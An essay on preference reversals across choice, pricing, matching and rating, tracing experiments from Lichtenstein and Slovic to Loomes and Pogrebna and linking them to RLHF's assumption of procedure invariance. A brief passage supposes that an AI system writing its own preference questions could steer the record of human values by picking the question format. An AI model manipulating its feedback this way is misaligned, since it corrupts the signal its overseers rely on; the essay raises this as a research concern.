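# Preference reversals across elicitation procedures and the fragility of learned rewards

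## What procedure invariance means and why reward learning assumes it

In a preference reversal, a person ranks one option above another when asked one way, but below it when asked another way. Psychologists have studied such reversals since the late 1960s, at first with simple bets. These reversals now also matter for AI, because engineers train AI systems on large collections of human judgements, usually with methods that rely on the ranking being the same however the question is asked.

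An early example of the problem comes from Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*, a web page with a recording of part of a conversation from May 1968. Lichtenstein, a psychologist, questioned a college student about two bets from an experiment he had just finished. One, now called an H bet, had a high chance of a modest prize, with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and 1 in 36 of losing 100. The other, called an L bet, had a low chance of a large prize, with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 in 36 of losing 150. Each was worth about 385 points per play on average. The student chose between the bets three times and took the H bet each time. He also bid for each bet separately three times, bidding 400 points every time for the H bet and 500, 650 and 550 for the L bet.

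In the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, the student admitted that his answers were "kind of strange" but saw no reason to change them. Lichtenstein then showed him how they could lose him points. She sold him the L bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the H bet, which he preferred, and bought the H bet back for 401. He was left with no bet, as at the start, and 149 fewer points, and she could have repeated the trades. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent. But he said that lowering his bid for the L bet to 399 would only make him look rational, since the bet was worth more to him than that, and that he wouldn't be happier playing the L bet.

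Suppose a machine has to learn what this student wants and then act for him. He chooses one bet but bids more for the other, and he stands by both responses. The designers have to decide which bet to record as the one he prefers, and that record may not match a preference he holds.

### Preferences, utilities and four ways of asking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "somebody prefers X to Y". A person's preferences make up a preference order if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, she prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z. A person's preferences may fail to meet either condition. For example, they are incomplete if she cannot say whether she would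 rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

A utility function assigns a number to every option so that a person prefers A to B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). Tversky and Kahneman explain in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that transitivity makes this possible, because each option can then have a value that does not depend on the other options available. Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and after him economists started from preferences and used utility to summarize them. How one finds out what a person prefers therefore matters a lot.

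In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) start from the idea that preference is an abstract relation in the theory of choice. It gets empirical content only from an elicitation procedure, which is a way of asking people what they prefer.

| Procedure | What the person does | How the answers give an order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Picks one option out of two or more | The option she picks ranks higher |
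| Pricing | Names a sum for each option, such as the most she would pay or the least she would sell for | The option with the higher price ranks higher |
| Matching | Fills in a missing value so that two options become equally attractive | Her value, set against the actual one, shows which option she favours |
| Rating | Gives each option a number on a scale, for attractiveness, say | The option with the higher number ranks higher |

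Matching is the least familiar of these. In an example from Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, one bet offers a 10% chance of $2,500 and the other offers $750 with a blank for the probability. The person fills in the probability that would make her like both bets equally. If she answers 40%, she should choose a 50% chance of $750 over the other bet, but choose the other bet over a 30% chance of $750.

The boundaries between these procedures are a little loose. Slovic's 1995 review article, *The Construction of Preference*, counts prices and ratings as forms of matching, which is reasonable, since a price is a sum that the person sets equal in value to the bet. Prices and ratings are still worth distinguishing because they can rank the same gambles differently, as Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found with buying prices and attractiveness ratings.

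### The pan balance and the sliding scale

Procedure invariance is the assumption that different ways of asking about preferences give the same preference order if they are equivalent under rational choice theory. For prices, this means that a person prefers a bet to a sum of money exactly when her price for the bet is higher than that sum, and is indifferent when the two are equal.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared measuring preference to weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance. Slovic adds that one can also weigh each object separately on a sliding scale. The pan balance corresponds to choice, and the sliding scale corresponds to matching in the broad sense that includes prices and ratings. We expect both instruments to give the same result because each object has a mass before anyone weighs it, and both instruments respond to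 that mass. The classical theory of preference likewise assumes that each person has a well-defined preference order, which different procedures reveal.

If the scale and the balance disagreed about the stones, we would suspect a faulty instrument and check both against a standard weight. We have no such standard for preferences, and we don't know whether the student has anything in him that corresponds to the stones' mass.

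Procedure invariance is easy to confuse with description invariance, the principle that rewording a problem should not change the answer. Failures of this second principle are called framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman report a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients survive the operation and the period just after it, and others read that 10 of 100 die. Of those given the survival figures, 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% of those given the mortality figures. Only the wording differed in that study, whereas Lichtenstein's student saw the bets worded the same way throughout but was given a different task.

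Test-retest stability is different again. It concerns whether a person gives the same answer to the same question at a later time, and on this the student did well. His choice never changed and neither did his bid for the H bet. His bids for the L bet wandered, but never came near 400. Repeating a question shows how noisy one procedure is, and it cannot show that another procedure would give the opposite ranking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list stability over time among the marks of a genuine preference, along with robustness to wording. Each of the student's two rankings would pass the test of time. (They also discuss "measurement invariance", a term from psychometrics with an unhelpfully similar name. It concerns whether a question means the same thing to different groups of people, for instance whether all of them read "helpful"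 as "informative".)

Transitivity is harder to separate from procedure invariance, because the student's preferences look intransitive. If procedure invariance holds, he is indifferent between the L bet and 550 points, and between the H bet and 400 points. He surely prefers 550 points to 400, so if his preferences were transitive he would prefer the L bet to the H bet, and he does not. But this argument assumes procedure invariance. Perhaps he said 550 only because he had to name a number, and would take 550 points over the L bet if offered that choice. Then his preferences may be transitive, and procedure invariance is what failed. Slovic concludes that a reversal implies a failure of transitivity, of procedure invariance, or of both. To find out which, an experimenter also has to offer people choices between the bets and sums of cash.

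### From human judgements to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems towards goals that are hard to write down as a formula. Researchers first used it on control problems, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one stage in a longer process that also teaches language models to follow instructions and trains them on tasks with checkable answers. Developers use RLHF mostly for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, where they have no correct answers to check against.

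The method has three steps, usually applied to a language model that can already follow instructions.

1. **Collect judgements.** Annotators, often crowdworkers, read a prompt and two responses and mark the better one. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, also list rankings of several responses, numerical scores, yes-or-no labels and written criticism.
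2. **Fit a reward model.** Engineers train a second model on these judgements to give any response a numerical score. It commonly has much the same architecture as the language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number.
3. **Optimise against it.** The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the expected score.

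The third step includes a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour. For a prompt x and a response y, the algorithm maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the language model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference copy. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. No human appears in this expression. During optimisation the score stands in for the annotators.

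The link between their judgements and the score is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) gives it as a ratio of exponentials, exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) turns this into the logistic function of a difference:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

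Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Conversely, if annotators pick A over B three times out of four, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities.

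The formula allows for inconsistent answers, but only as random variation around a fixed difference between two responses' scores. Because every response to a prompt gets one number, the scores form a complete and transitive order however inconsistent the annotators were. The reward model is in effect a utility function with added noise.

### No term for the question

The probability depends only on r(A) and r(B), with no term for whether the annotator chose, priced, matched or rated. Representing the procedure q would require something like r(A, q), or a separate term for how q shifts the answer. Without either, anyone who pools answers from several formats assumes that they all reflect the same r. For the student, pooling three choices that favor the H bet with three pairs of bids that favor the L bet would give a reward gap of zero. That means indifference, but he was not indifferent under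 either procedure.

Developers often convert preference data from one format into another. Jiang and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a series of models whose method was later used in ChatGPT, on rankings of several responses, which the developers split into every possible pair. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and treating these as six comparisons assumes that a person who ranked all four at once would have given the same answers if asked about each pair separately. Other developers build pairs from upvotes on question-and-answer sites and count the answer with more votes as the preferred one, although it's possible that no voter ever compared the two. Both shortcuts may be fine in practice, but they rely on procedure invariance.

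The standard recipe leaves out the elicitation format, although the mathematics doesn't require this. Some developers add a margin to the formula to reflect how strongly the annotator preferred one response, but the margin doesn't record the format. At least one group has included a short description of the rating task in the reward model's input.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, says developers implicitly treat preference judgements as "method-independent", so that one annotation per pair is enough. Wu's term is wider than procedure invariance, since it also covers differences between annotators and between framings. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point to control theory, the source of RLHF's optimisation methods, as the origin of the assumption. In control theory, an engineer can state the objective, such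 as using as little energy as possible, and the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. RLHF replaced that reward with human preferences and kept the methods, so the assumption looks inherited more than argued for. Economists adopted invariance in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman remark that it is so basic that theorists tacitly assume it and don't state it as an axiom to test.

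A developer could fairly reply that when one response is plainly better, every format will probably agree, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many annotation tasks are like this. The developer could also point out that a dataset made up only of pairwise choices contains no conflict between formats. This is a weaker defence, because the student's three choices are also perfectly consistent and contain no trace of his bids. The reward model also scores responses one at a time, which is not the task the annotators did.

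So far people have written the questions, but the learner already influences what they ask about, since in RLHF's original loop each new round of comparisons comes from the system's own recent behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts RLHF with Atari games, where a program learns in an external environment. It describes RLHF's environment as "partly social", because the reward comes from human judgement, which can depend on how one asks. The student ranks the H bet higher when asked to choose and the L bet higher when asked to bid, so a system that also picked the format could get either ranking into the data without telling him anything false. Could an AI system that designs its own questions steer the record of what people value in this way, and what would prevent it?

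## Choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein had reason to expect the answers her student gave. In a 1968 study, she and Slovic asked people about simple gambles, such as a 30% chance of winning $16 and a 70% chance of losing $4, and looked at how the features of each gamble related to their answers. According to Slovic, the probabilities had the most influence on choices and ratings of attractiveness, while the sums of money had the most influence on buying and selling prices. People's prices tracked the amount they could win when they liked a bet and the amount they could lose when they disliked it.

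If people give the prize more weight when pricing a bet than when choosing between bets, some pairs should lead them to choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed such pairs for three experiments. Each pair consisted of an H bet and an L bet with roughly the same expected value, or average payout per play. In one pair, the H bet offered a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, while the L bet offered a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. The expected value was $3.95 for the H bet and $3.94 for the L bet.

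### Three experiments and a casino

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose a bet from each pair and, after about an hour of other work, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They knew that no money would change hands. They chose the H bet about half the time. Yet 127 of them, or 73%, priced the L bet higher in every pair from which they had chosen the H bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the L bet but pricing the H bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

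Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen. For choices of the H bet, the average rating was 3.10 when the student went on to reverse and 3.06 when he didn't. The odd part of the data was the prices of the L bets, which averaged $3.56 above expected value, while the prices of the H bets averaged seven cents below it.

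The second experiment asked for buying prices instead and used 49 pairs. People bid less as buyers than as sellers, and bids for the L bets were now slightly below expected value. Reversals became less common, though 46 of the 66 participants still made the predicted kind at a higher rate than the opposite kind. Because the pairs varied so much, Lichtenstein and Slovic could also see which features influenced choices and which influenced bids. The larger the L bet's possible loss was compared with the H bet's, the more people chose the H bet (a correlation of 0.82), but bids were unaffected. The ratio between the two prizes correlated 0.55 with the number of people who bid more for the L bet, but did not correlate with their choices. It is hard to see how a single underlying value could produce both the choices and the bids.

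In the third experiment, 14 men, tested one at a time, played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. The first of the six pairs was the student's two bets. Each man answered every question three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. The men gave their selling prices under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure. The seller names a price, and then a spin of the wheel determines an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the experimenter buys the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise the seller plays the bet. The seller's price affects whether the bet is sold but not how much the experimenter pays, so the seller does best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to him. He may miss an offer he would have liked if he names more, or sell for too little if he names less.

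These precautions did not remove the effect. Six of the 14 men priced the L bet higher every time they had chosen the H bet, and five more did so some of the time. Of the 11 men interviewed afterwards, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the experimenter explained how their answers would let her drain their points, and two refused to change anything.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether plain error could account for the results. Suppose everyone has one true preference, and misreports it at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let p be the proportion of cases in which people truly prefer the H bet. The four observed proportions then fix p through the equation

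p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

where a is the share of cases in which both answers favour the H bet, d the share in which both favour the L bet, b the share of standard reversals and c the share of opposite ones. In the first experiment these were 8.5%, 45.9%, 42.5% and 3.1%, which gives about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25 for any p. The other two experiments also gave values above the limit, so error of this kind cannot be the whole story. (More elaborate models of random choice came later.)

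The best-known figure comes from a further study, which Lichtenstein and Slovic ran on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas and published in 1973. In a typical pair, the H bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24, and the L bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten of losing 5. A chip was worth 25 cents, and each bet was worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the L bet higher about 88% of the time, and 87% of the time when they had chosen the H bet. Their choices therefore barely helped predict which bet they would price higher. The 87% is for this pair only, and most later studies count reversals as a share of all answers, which gives lower numbers.

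### Economists try to remove the effect

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, any of which might make the reversals irrelevant to economics. For example, people might not try hard without proper incentives, might ask high prices out of bargaining habit, might be indifferent but have no way to say so, or might behave oddly because psychologists were running the experiment. Grether and Plott controlled for these possibilities, had economists conduct the sessions, and still found many reversals.

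Slovic recounts that Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) raised the payoffs and made one bet in a pair worth more than the other, so that a mistake would cost something. Reilly (1982) put the money on a desk in front of the participant and increased the possible losses. Reversals persisted in both studies, though at a somewhat lower rate in Reilly's than in Grether and Plott's. By then small stakes and misunderstanding looked like poor explanations for reversals, at least when people answer only once or a few times.

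### A sum of cash between the two prices

A reversal means that transitivity, procedure invariance, or both have failed, and none of these experiments showed which. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman investigated this in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). If C_H and C_L are a person's prices for the H bet and the L bet, a standard reversal occurs when she chooses the H bet even though C_L is greater than C_H.

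To find out which assumption was at fault, the experimenters fixed a sum of cash X in advance and also had people choose between X and each bet. These choices are informative when X falls between the two prices (C_L > X > C_H). Taken at face value, such prices mean that the person prefers the L bet to X and X to the H bet, but her choices may not match.

| L bet or X? | H bet or X? | Diagnosis for a person who chose H over L |
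|---|---|---|
| L bet | X | Intransitive preferences: H over L, L over X, X over H |
| X | X | She overpriced the L bet |
| L bet | H bet | She underpriced the H bet |
| X | H bet | She did both |

The student priced his L bet at 550 points and his H bet at 400, so X could be 500. If he took 500 points over either bet, he would belong in the second row, because he priced the L bet at more than a sum he preferred to it. "Overpriced" here means only that the price was too high to match his choices. Slovic adds that using this label doesn't make choice the true preference.

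Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also replaced BDM with a simpler way of paying people. The experimenters drew a pair of bets at random, and the participant had a 50% chance of playing the bet she had chosen and a 50% chance of playing the one she had priced higher, so only the order of her prices mattered. A participant who answered consistently was certain to play the bet she favoured, while one who reversed had an equal chance of playing either. Even if some participants liked leaving the bet to chance, that could not explain why one kind of reversal is so much more common, because both kinds gave the same odds.

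Participants chose the H bet in 74% of cases and priced it higher in 34%. Standard reversals made up 45% of the answers and opposite ones 4%. In 620 cases, the sum X fell where it could reveal the cause of a standard reversal. Only 10% of these showed intransitive preferences, while 65.5% came from overpricing the L bet alone and the remaining quarter from underpricing the H bet, with or without overpricing the L bet. On these figures, procedure invariance failed about nine times as often as transitivity. Later work has found faults in the method, but the main conclusion has held up well for bets.

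### Why the L bet gets too high a price

Lichtenstein and Slovic's first explanation was that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount to win and adjust downward. With an H bet they start close to the right answer, since a 99% chance of $4 is worth nearly $4. With an L bet they need to adjust much further and stop too soon, so they price it too high. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. Some participants set prices by subtracting a constant from the prize. One defended his bid for a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning 900 points by noting that he had asked for less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was far below a half, he replied, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29".

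The 1990 diagnosis led to a more general idea, scale compatibility, which holds that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, but probabilities are not. Slovic gives two reasons to expect an effect. Translating an attribute from other units takes effort, introduces error and may weaken the attribute's influence. A question about dollars also directs attention to dollars. Schkade and Johnson (1989) found some evidence of this second process by having people uncover information about the bets with a computer mouse. Participants whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. Other participants showed little difference.

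A simple model captures the idea for bets that pay a prize X with probability P and otherwise nothing. (X is now a prize, no longer the sum of cash.) In choice, a person takes the bet with the higher value of

log P + a log X

and in pricing she gives the higher price to the bet with the higher value of

log P + b log X

Scale compatibility means that b is larger than a. Since taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the bets, we can compare them by P × X^a in choice and by P × X^b in pricing.

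Take an H bet with 28 chances in 36 of winning $10, and an L bet with 3 chances in 36 of winning $100. The H bet's chance of winning is 28/3, or about 9.3, times as high, and the L bet's prize is 10 times as large. The H bet comes out ahead as long as 10 to the power of the exponent is below 9.3, so the order flips at an exponent of about 0.97. With a = 0.9, the H bet scores 6.2 and the L bet 5.3, and the person chooses the H bet. With b = 1.1, the scores are 9.8 and 13.2, and she prices the L bet higher. (The scores give only the order of her prices, not the prices themselves.)

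In the model, a person reverses only if the flipping point of a pair lies between her two exponents. Someone with exponents of 0.5 and 0.9 would favour the H bet both times, and someone with 1 and 1.2 would favour the L bet both times. For two bets with equal expected values the flipping point is exactly 1, which helps explain why the experimenters' matched pairs produced reversals so often. The opposite reversal, which is rare, would need a to be larger than b. Still, with two adjustable numbers per person it is easy to fit a reversal after the fact, so changing the units is a better test of scale compatibility.

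Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) tested for reversals with prizes that were not money, such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. If reversals occur partly because prices and prizes are both in dollars, they should be less common with these prizes. They fell from 41% with money to 24%. Since many reversals remained, a shared unit can't be the only cause. Part of the remainder may come from the prominence effect, in which people give the more important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching.

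Delayed payments provide another test because they involve no gamble. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used four pairs of payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Across the four pairs, participants chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but when they named the smallest immediate sum they would accept instead of each payment, they put the higher figure on the later one 75% of the time. More than half the answers were reversals. Ratings of attractiveness did not reverse the choices. Ratings aren't in dollars, so scale compatibility would not lead them to favour the larger payment.

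Ratings and prices may also differ because people combine a bet's attributes differently in the two tasks. Mellers and colleagues proposed this after finding results that did not fit a model in which the format changes only how much each attribute counts. Under some conditions, people seemed to add a bet's probability and the value of its prize when rating, and to multiply them when pricing. When people multiply, a bigger prize matters more if they are likely to win it, and when they add, it matters equally at any probability. The subjective values of the probabilities and prizes could stay the same in both tasks. In the two-exponent model, by contrast, the rule stays the same and a weight changes. Procedure invariance fails in both accounts.

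### Regret, mixtures and chance

Several economists preferred explanations that did not depend on the question format. One is regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden applied to reversals in 1983. On this theory, a person judges an option partly by how she would feel on seeing what the other one would have paid. If she gives up the L bet for a modest sum, she might miss a very large prize, which makes the bet more attractive. If she gives up the same sum for the H bet, she might end up with nothing, which makes the sum more attractive. She may therefore prefer the L bet to the sum and the sum to the H bet, yet still choose the H bet over the L bet. Her prices accurately reflect these circular preferences. If the theory explains reversals, people who reverse should also show the circle when they only make choices, but few did in the 1990 data.

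A second proposal, from Holt (1986) and Karni and Safra (1987), was to keep transitivity and give up the independence axiom of expected utility theory. According to that axiom, a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in its place. BDM relies on the axiom because the seller faces a gamble over random offers, some of which leave her with cash and some with the bet. If her preferences violate the axiom, the best price to name may not be the sum she finds as good as the bet. She would then seem to reverse even though her preferences are transitive and she answers each question correctly. This was a fair criticism of the experiments that used BDM, and independence may well fail, but reversals can occur without its failure. The 1971 students who only imagined selling their bets reversed too, as did the 1990 participants, who were not paid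 through BDM. Reversals also occur with delayed payments, which have no probabilities for the axiom to apply to.

Random choice is a more serious rival explanation. People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and this can create a lopsided pattern even when their underlying preferences are transitive. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, give an example in which 100 people would each choose the H bet over the L bet half the time. They value both bets at the same sum on average, but their answers about the L bet vary more. If offered a somewhat larger sum, each would still take the L bet over it 27% of the time, but the H bet only 7% of the time. The chance of choosing H over L, L over the sum, and the sum over H, the circle that matches a standard reversal, is 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93, so 12 or 13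 of the 100 would do so. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, so two or three would. An experimenter who asked each question once could mistake this imbalance for a systematic preference.

Pricing an L bet is also harder. MacCrimmon and Smith (1986) pointed out that an unsure person could give an L bet a wide range of prices without being obviously wrong, and that most of this range is above any sensible price for the H bet. They expected the asymmetry to run the other way if people answered with a probability instead of a sum of money. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people stated probability equivalents, meaning a chance of winning a fixed prize that is as good as the bet. A model of random choice could explain the remaining reversals, but explaining the higher rate with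 money answers also required an effect of the response format. The result fits scale compatibility and MacCrimmon and Smith's idea about equally well, because answering in probabilities changes both the units and the range of plausible answers.

Loomes and Pogrebna's own experiments are the strongest evidence on whether chance alone can explain these reversals, because they repeated every question. In one experiment, 184 people chose eight times between an H bet with an 80% chance of £12 and an L bet with a 25% chance of £50. They also chose between each bet and a series of sure amounts, four times per amount. The experimenters used these choices to estimate the sum at which each person would be equally likely to take the bet or the cash. Finally, participants valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider that always started at zero. The instructions did not mention prices, buying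 or selling.

When the experimenters inferred the bets' values from choices, only 13 of the 184 people reversed, 12 of them in the standard direction. When they used the median of each person's direct valuations, 117 people reversed in the standard direction and one in the other. The same people answered about the same bets in the same session, so if intransitive preferences were the main cause, the first count should have been nearly as high as the second. Noise doesn't easily explain the data either, because 85 people chose the H bet all eight times yet valued the L bet at more than £12, the most the H bet can pay.

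Direct valuation raised the average value of the L bet from £6.55 to £18.32, but that of the H bet only from £8.18 to £8.87. So people overvalued both bets compared with their choices, as one would expect if they start from the prize and adjust downward too little. The 1990 study had reported some underpricing of the H bet, but Loomes and Pogrebna doubt that its payment scheme could support claims about the size of the errors, since participants had an incentive only to get the order of their prices right.

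Each method was also quite consistent internally. A person who put a high value on one L bet tended to put a high value on another (a rank correlation of 0.92), but the values she gave the L bet directly were only weakly correlated with those inferred from her choices (0.17). People who collect such data would normally check for consistency within a format, and that check would miss the disagreement because both formats pass it.

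### Delayed payments turn out differently

Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, applied the same design to delayed payments. Their participants considered £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years, one of the four pairs from 1990 with the currency changed. As in 1990, the payments were hypothetical. Among the 102 people whose answers allowed a comparison, direct valuation produced 47 standard reversals, in which people chose the earlier payment but wanted more cash to give up the later one, and one opposite reversal. Inferring values from repeated choices still produced 38 standard reversals and two opposite ones. Ignoring differences of £25 or less reduced these to 29 and one. Using choices throughout therefore left most of the reversals in place, whereas it had removed most of them with bets.

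The 1990 study attributed only about 15% of its reversals for delayed payments to intransitivity. Li and Loomes attribute the difference to how the study used the fixed sum. Its method could identify a reversal's cause only when the sum fell between a person's two prices, which excluded nearly two-thirds of the reversals for delayed payments and just under half of those for bets. The method also could not detect when someone had overpriced both options.

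They give the example of a person who chooses the earlier payment over the later one. When she chooses between each payment and cash, she values the later one at £925 and the earlier one at £875. When asked for values directly, she overstates both, giving £1,250 for the later payment and £1,150 for the earlier one. The 1990 method would count her case because the fixed sum of £1,200 falls between these two figures. She would take £1,200 over either payment, so the method would conclude that she overpriced the later one. Her preferences are in fact intransitive, but it takes an offer of about £900 to show it. She would choose the later payment over £900 and £900 over the earlier payment, yet she chooses the earlier payment over the later one.

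The same flaw could have hidden intransitive preferences about bets. Loomes and Pogrebna looked for them using a range of sums and found few, so bets and delayed payments seem to differ. Reversals between bets come overwhelmingly from failures of procedure invariance, whereas for delayed payments both procedure invariance and transitivity fail. Regret theory's general claim that preferences can be intransitive therefore deserves more credit than it got after 1990, though each of these newer experiments used only one or two pairs of options.

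Li and Loomes also had people mark each choice as definite or probable, and more than half of the choices between the two payments were only probable. The direct valuations looked as if nearly everyone who had "probably" preferred the cash now preferred the later payment. Uncertain people seem to have named high values, which is close to what MacCrimmon and Smith suggested about bets. The high values aren't obviously the mistake. The average direct valuation of the later payment implies a return of 10.8% a year, while the average inferred from choices implies 22.9%, and Li and Loomes note that the lower rate is more in line with ordinary economic activity.

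Difficulty may therefore explain much of when people reverse, while the units of the answer help explain the direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in 1971 that rough pricing methods can be sensible, because they save effort and usually give results close to the best ones, provided nobody has designed the situation to exploit the shortcuts. Their own experiments deliberately broke this condition, and a system that wrote its own questions could break it too.

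### When markets remove reversals

Trading did not by itself eliminate reversals, even though it gives people a reason to exploit one another's inconsistent prices. Slovic reports that reversals still appeared when Knez and Smith (1986) let participants trade bets with one another, and when Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) used a procedure that took money from anyone whose prices and choices conflicted. Chu and Chu (1990) eliminated them in a market with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

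Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, separated some of these factors. They used a second-price auction, in which the winner trades at the next-best bid, so participants do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. In the first round, participants reversed in the usual way, with or without financial incentives and despite immediate feedback. After five rounds, their bids generally agreed with their choices, and standard reversals were no more common than opposite ones. People who priced the bets individually through BDM began with similar results, but by the fifth repetition their results differed from those of the auction. Repetition and money were therefore not enough by themselves, and something about bidding against other people seems to have mattered.

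The finding limits how far the bet experiments generalise. Professional traders who price similar things every day, and lose money when they get it wrong, may show few reversals. But people needed several rounds with the same kind of item, and a clear signal after each one, to correct their reversals. Standard RLHF gives annotators no such signal, and they lose nothing if a different format would have reversed their ranking.

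## How comparing, matching and judging singly change which attribute counts most

The prominence effect, the extra weight that an option's more important attribute gets in choice compared with matching, also appears in decisions that don't involve bets. Slovic first observed it in a 1975 study of how people choose between equally attractive options. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, describe one of its tasks, which involved two baseball players. One had a batting average of .273 and 26 home runs. Participants wrote down how many home runs the other, with an average of .287, would need to be equally valuable to the team. In a later session they chose between the players they had matched. People who value two players equally should pick each about half the time, but these participants tended to pick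 the one with the better batting average, the more important attribute. Slovic adds that they also tended to favour quality over speed when choosing between typists they had matched.

### Inferring a preference from a matching answer

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic built a general theory on this finding in 1988. One of their problems described two candidates for a production engineer job, in which technical knowledge mattered more than human relations.

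| | Technical knowledge | Human relations |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 86 | 76 |
| Candidate B | 78 | 91 |

When asked to choose between two candidates, 65% of participants picked candidate A. Other participants saw the same scores with one missing and filled in the value that would make the two candidates equally attractive.

These answers imply preferences, as do the missing probabilities people fill in for bets. If A's technical score is missing and a participant writes 90, she should prefer B, because A's real score is only 86. If one of B's scores is missing, an answer above B's real score implies a preference for A. By this measure, only 34% of the matching answers favoured A. Different people did the two tasks, so the data don't show which individuals would have reversed. But if the groups were alike, at least 31% of people would choose A and then give a matching answer that favours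 B.

The gap was much larger in a problem about road safety. Programme X would cut yearly traffic deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of participants chose X. It costs $43 million more than Y and saves 70 more lives, or about $614,000 for each extra life, so people who chose X acted as if a life were worth at least that much.

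Only 4% of the matching answers favoured X. For example, someone who sees the problem without X's cost and fills in $40 million is willing to spend $28 million more than Y costs to save 70 more people, or $400,000 each, so she should reject X at its actual cost of $55 million. A transport ministry would conclude that most people want to pay $614,000 to save a life if it asked the public to choose, but that almost nobody does if it asked them to fill in the blank.

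Tversky, Sattath and Slovic also tried two procedures that fell between plain choice (C) and plain matching (M). C* was closer to choice, and M* was closer to matching. Answers favoured the more important attribute most often in C, then in C*, then in M*, and least often in M. So a fairly small change in the question shifted the answers, and the effect does not depend on comparing two very different tasks.

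### An easy choice to defend

The proposed explanation is that choice lets people avoid a trade-off. Someone choosing between the road programmes can decide that lives matter more than money and pick the programme that saves more lives. Slovic calls this lexicographic reasoning, after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter before their second. It takes less effort than weighing lives against dollars, and people can use it to justify their choice to themselves and others. Someone who has to fill in a missing cost must instead decide how many dollars 70 lives are worth. Fischer and Hawkins (1993) extended the idea to other tasks, proposing that the prominent attribute also counts for more when people judge how strongly they prefer something, a qualitative task like choice, than when they name a sum of money.

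The data are consistent with people thinking as carefully about choices as about matching answers, or more carefully. A person may think hard about the road programmes and choose X because they decide that a government shouldn't save money by letting 70 people die. The same person may give a matching number with little thought, just because the form requires one.

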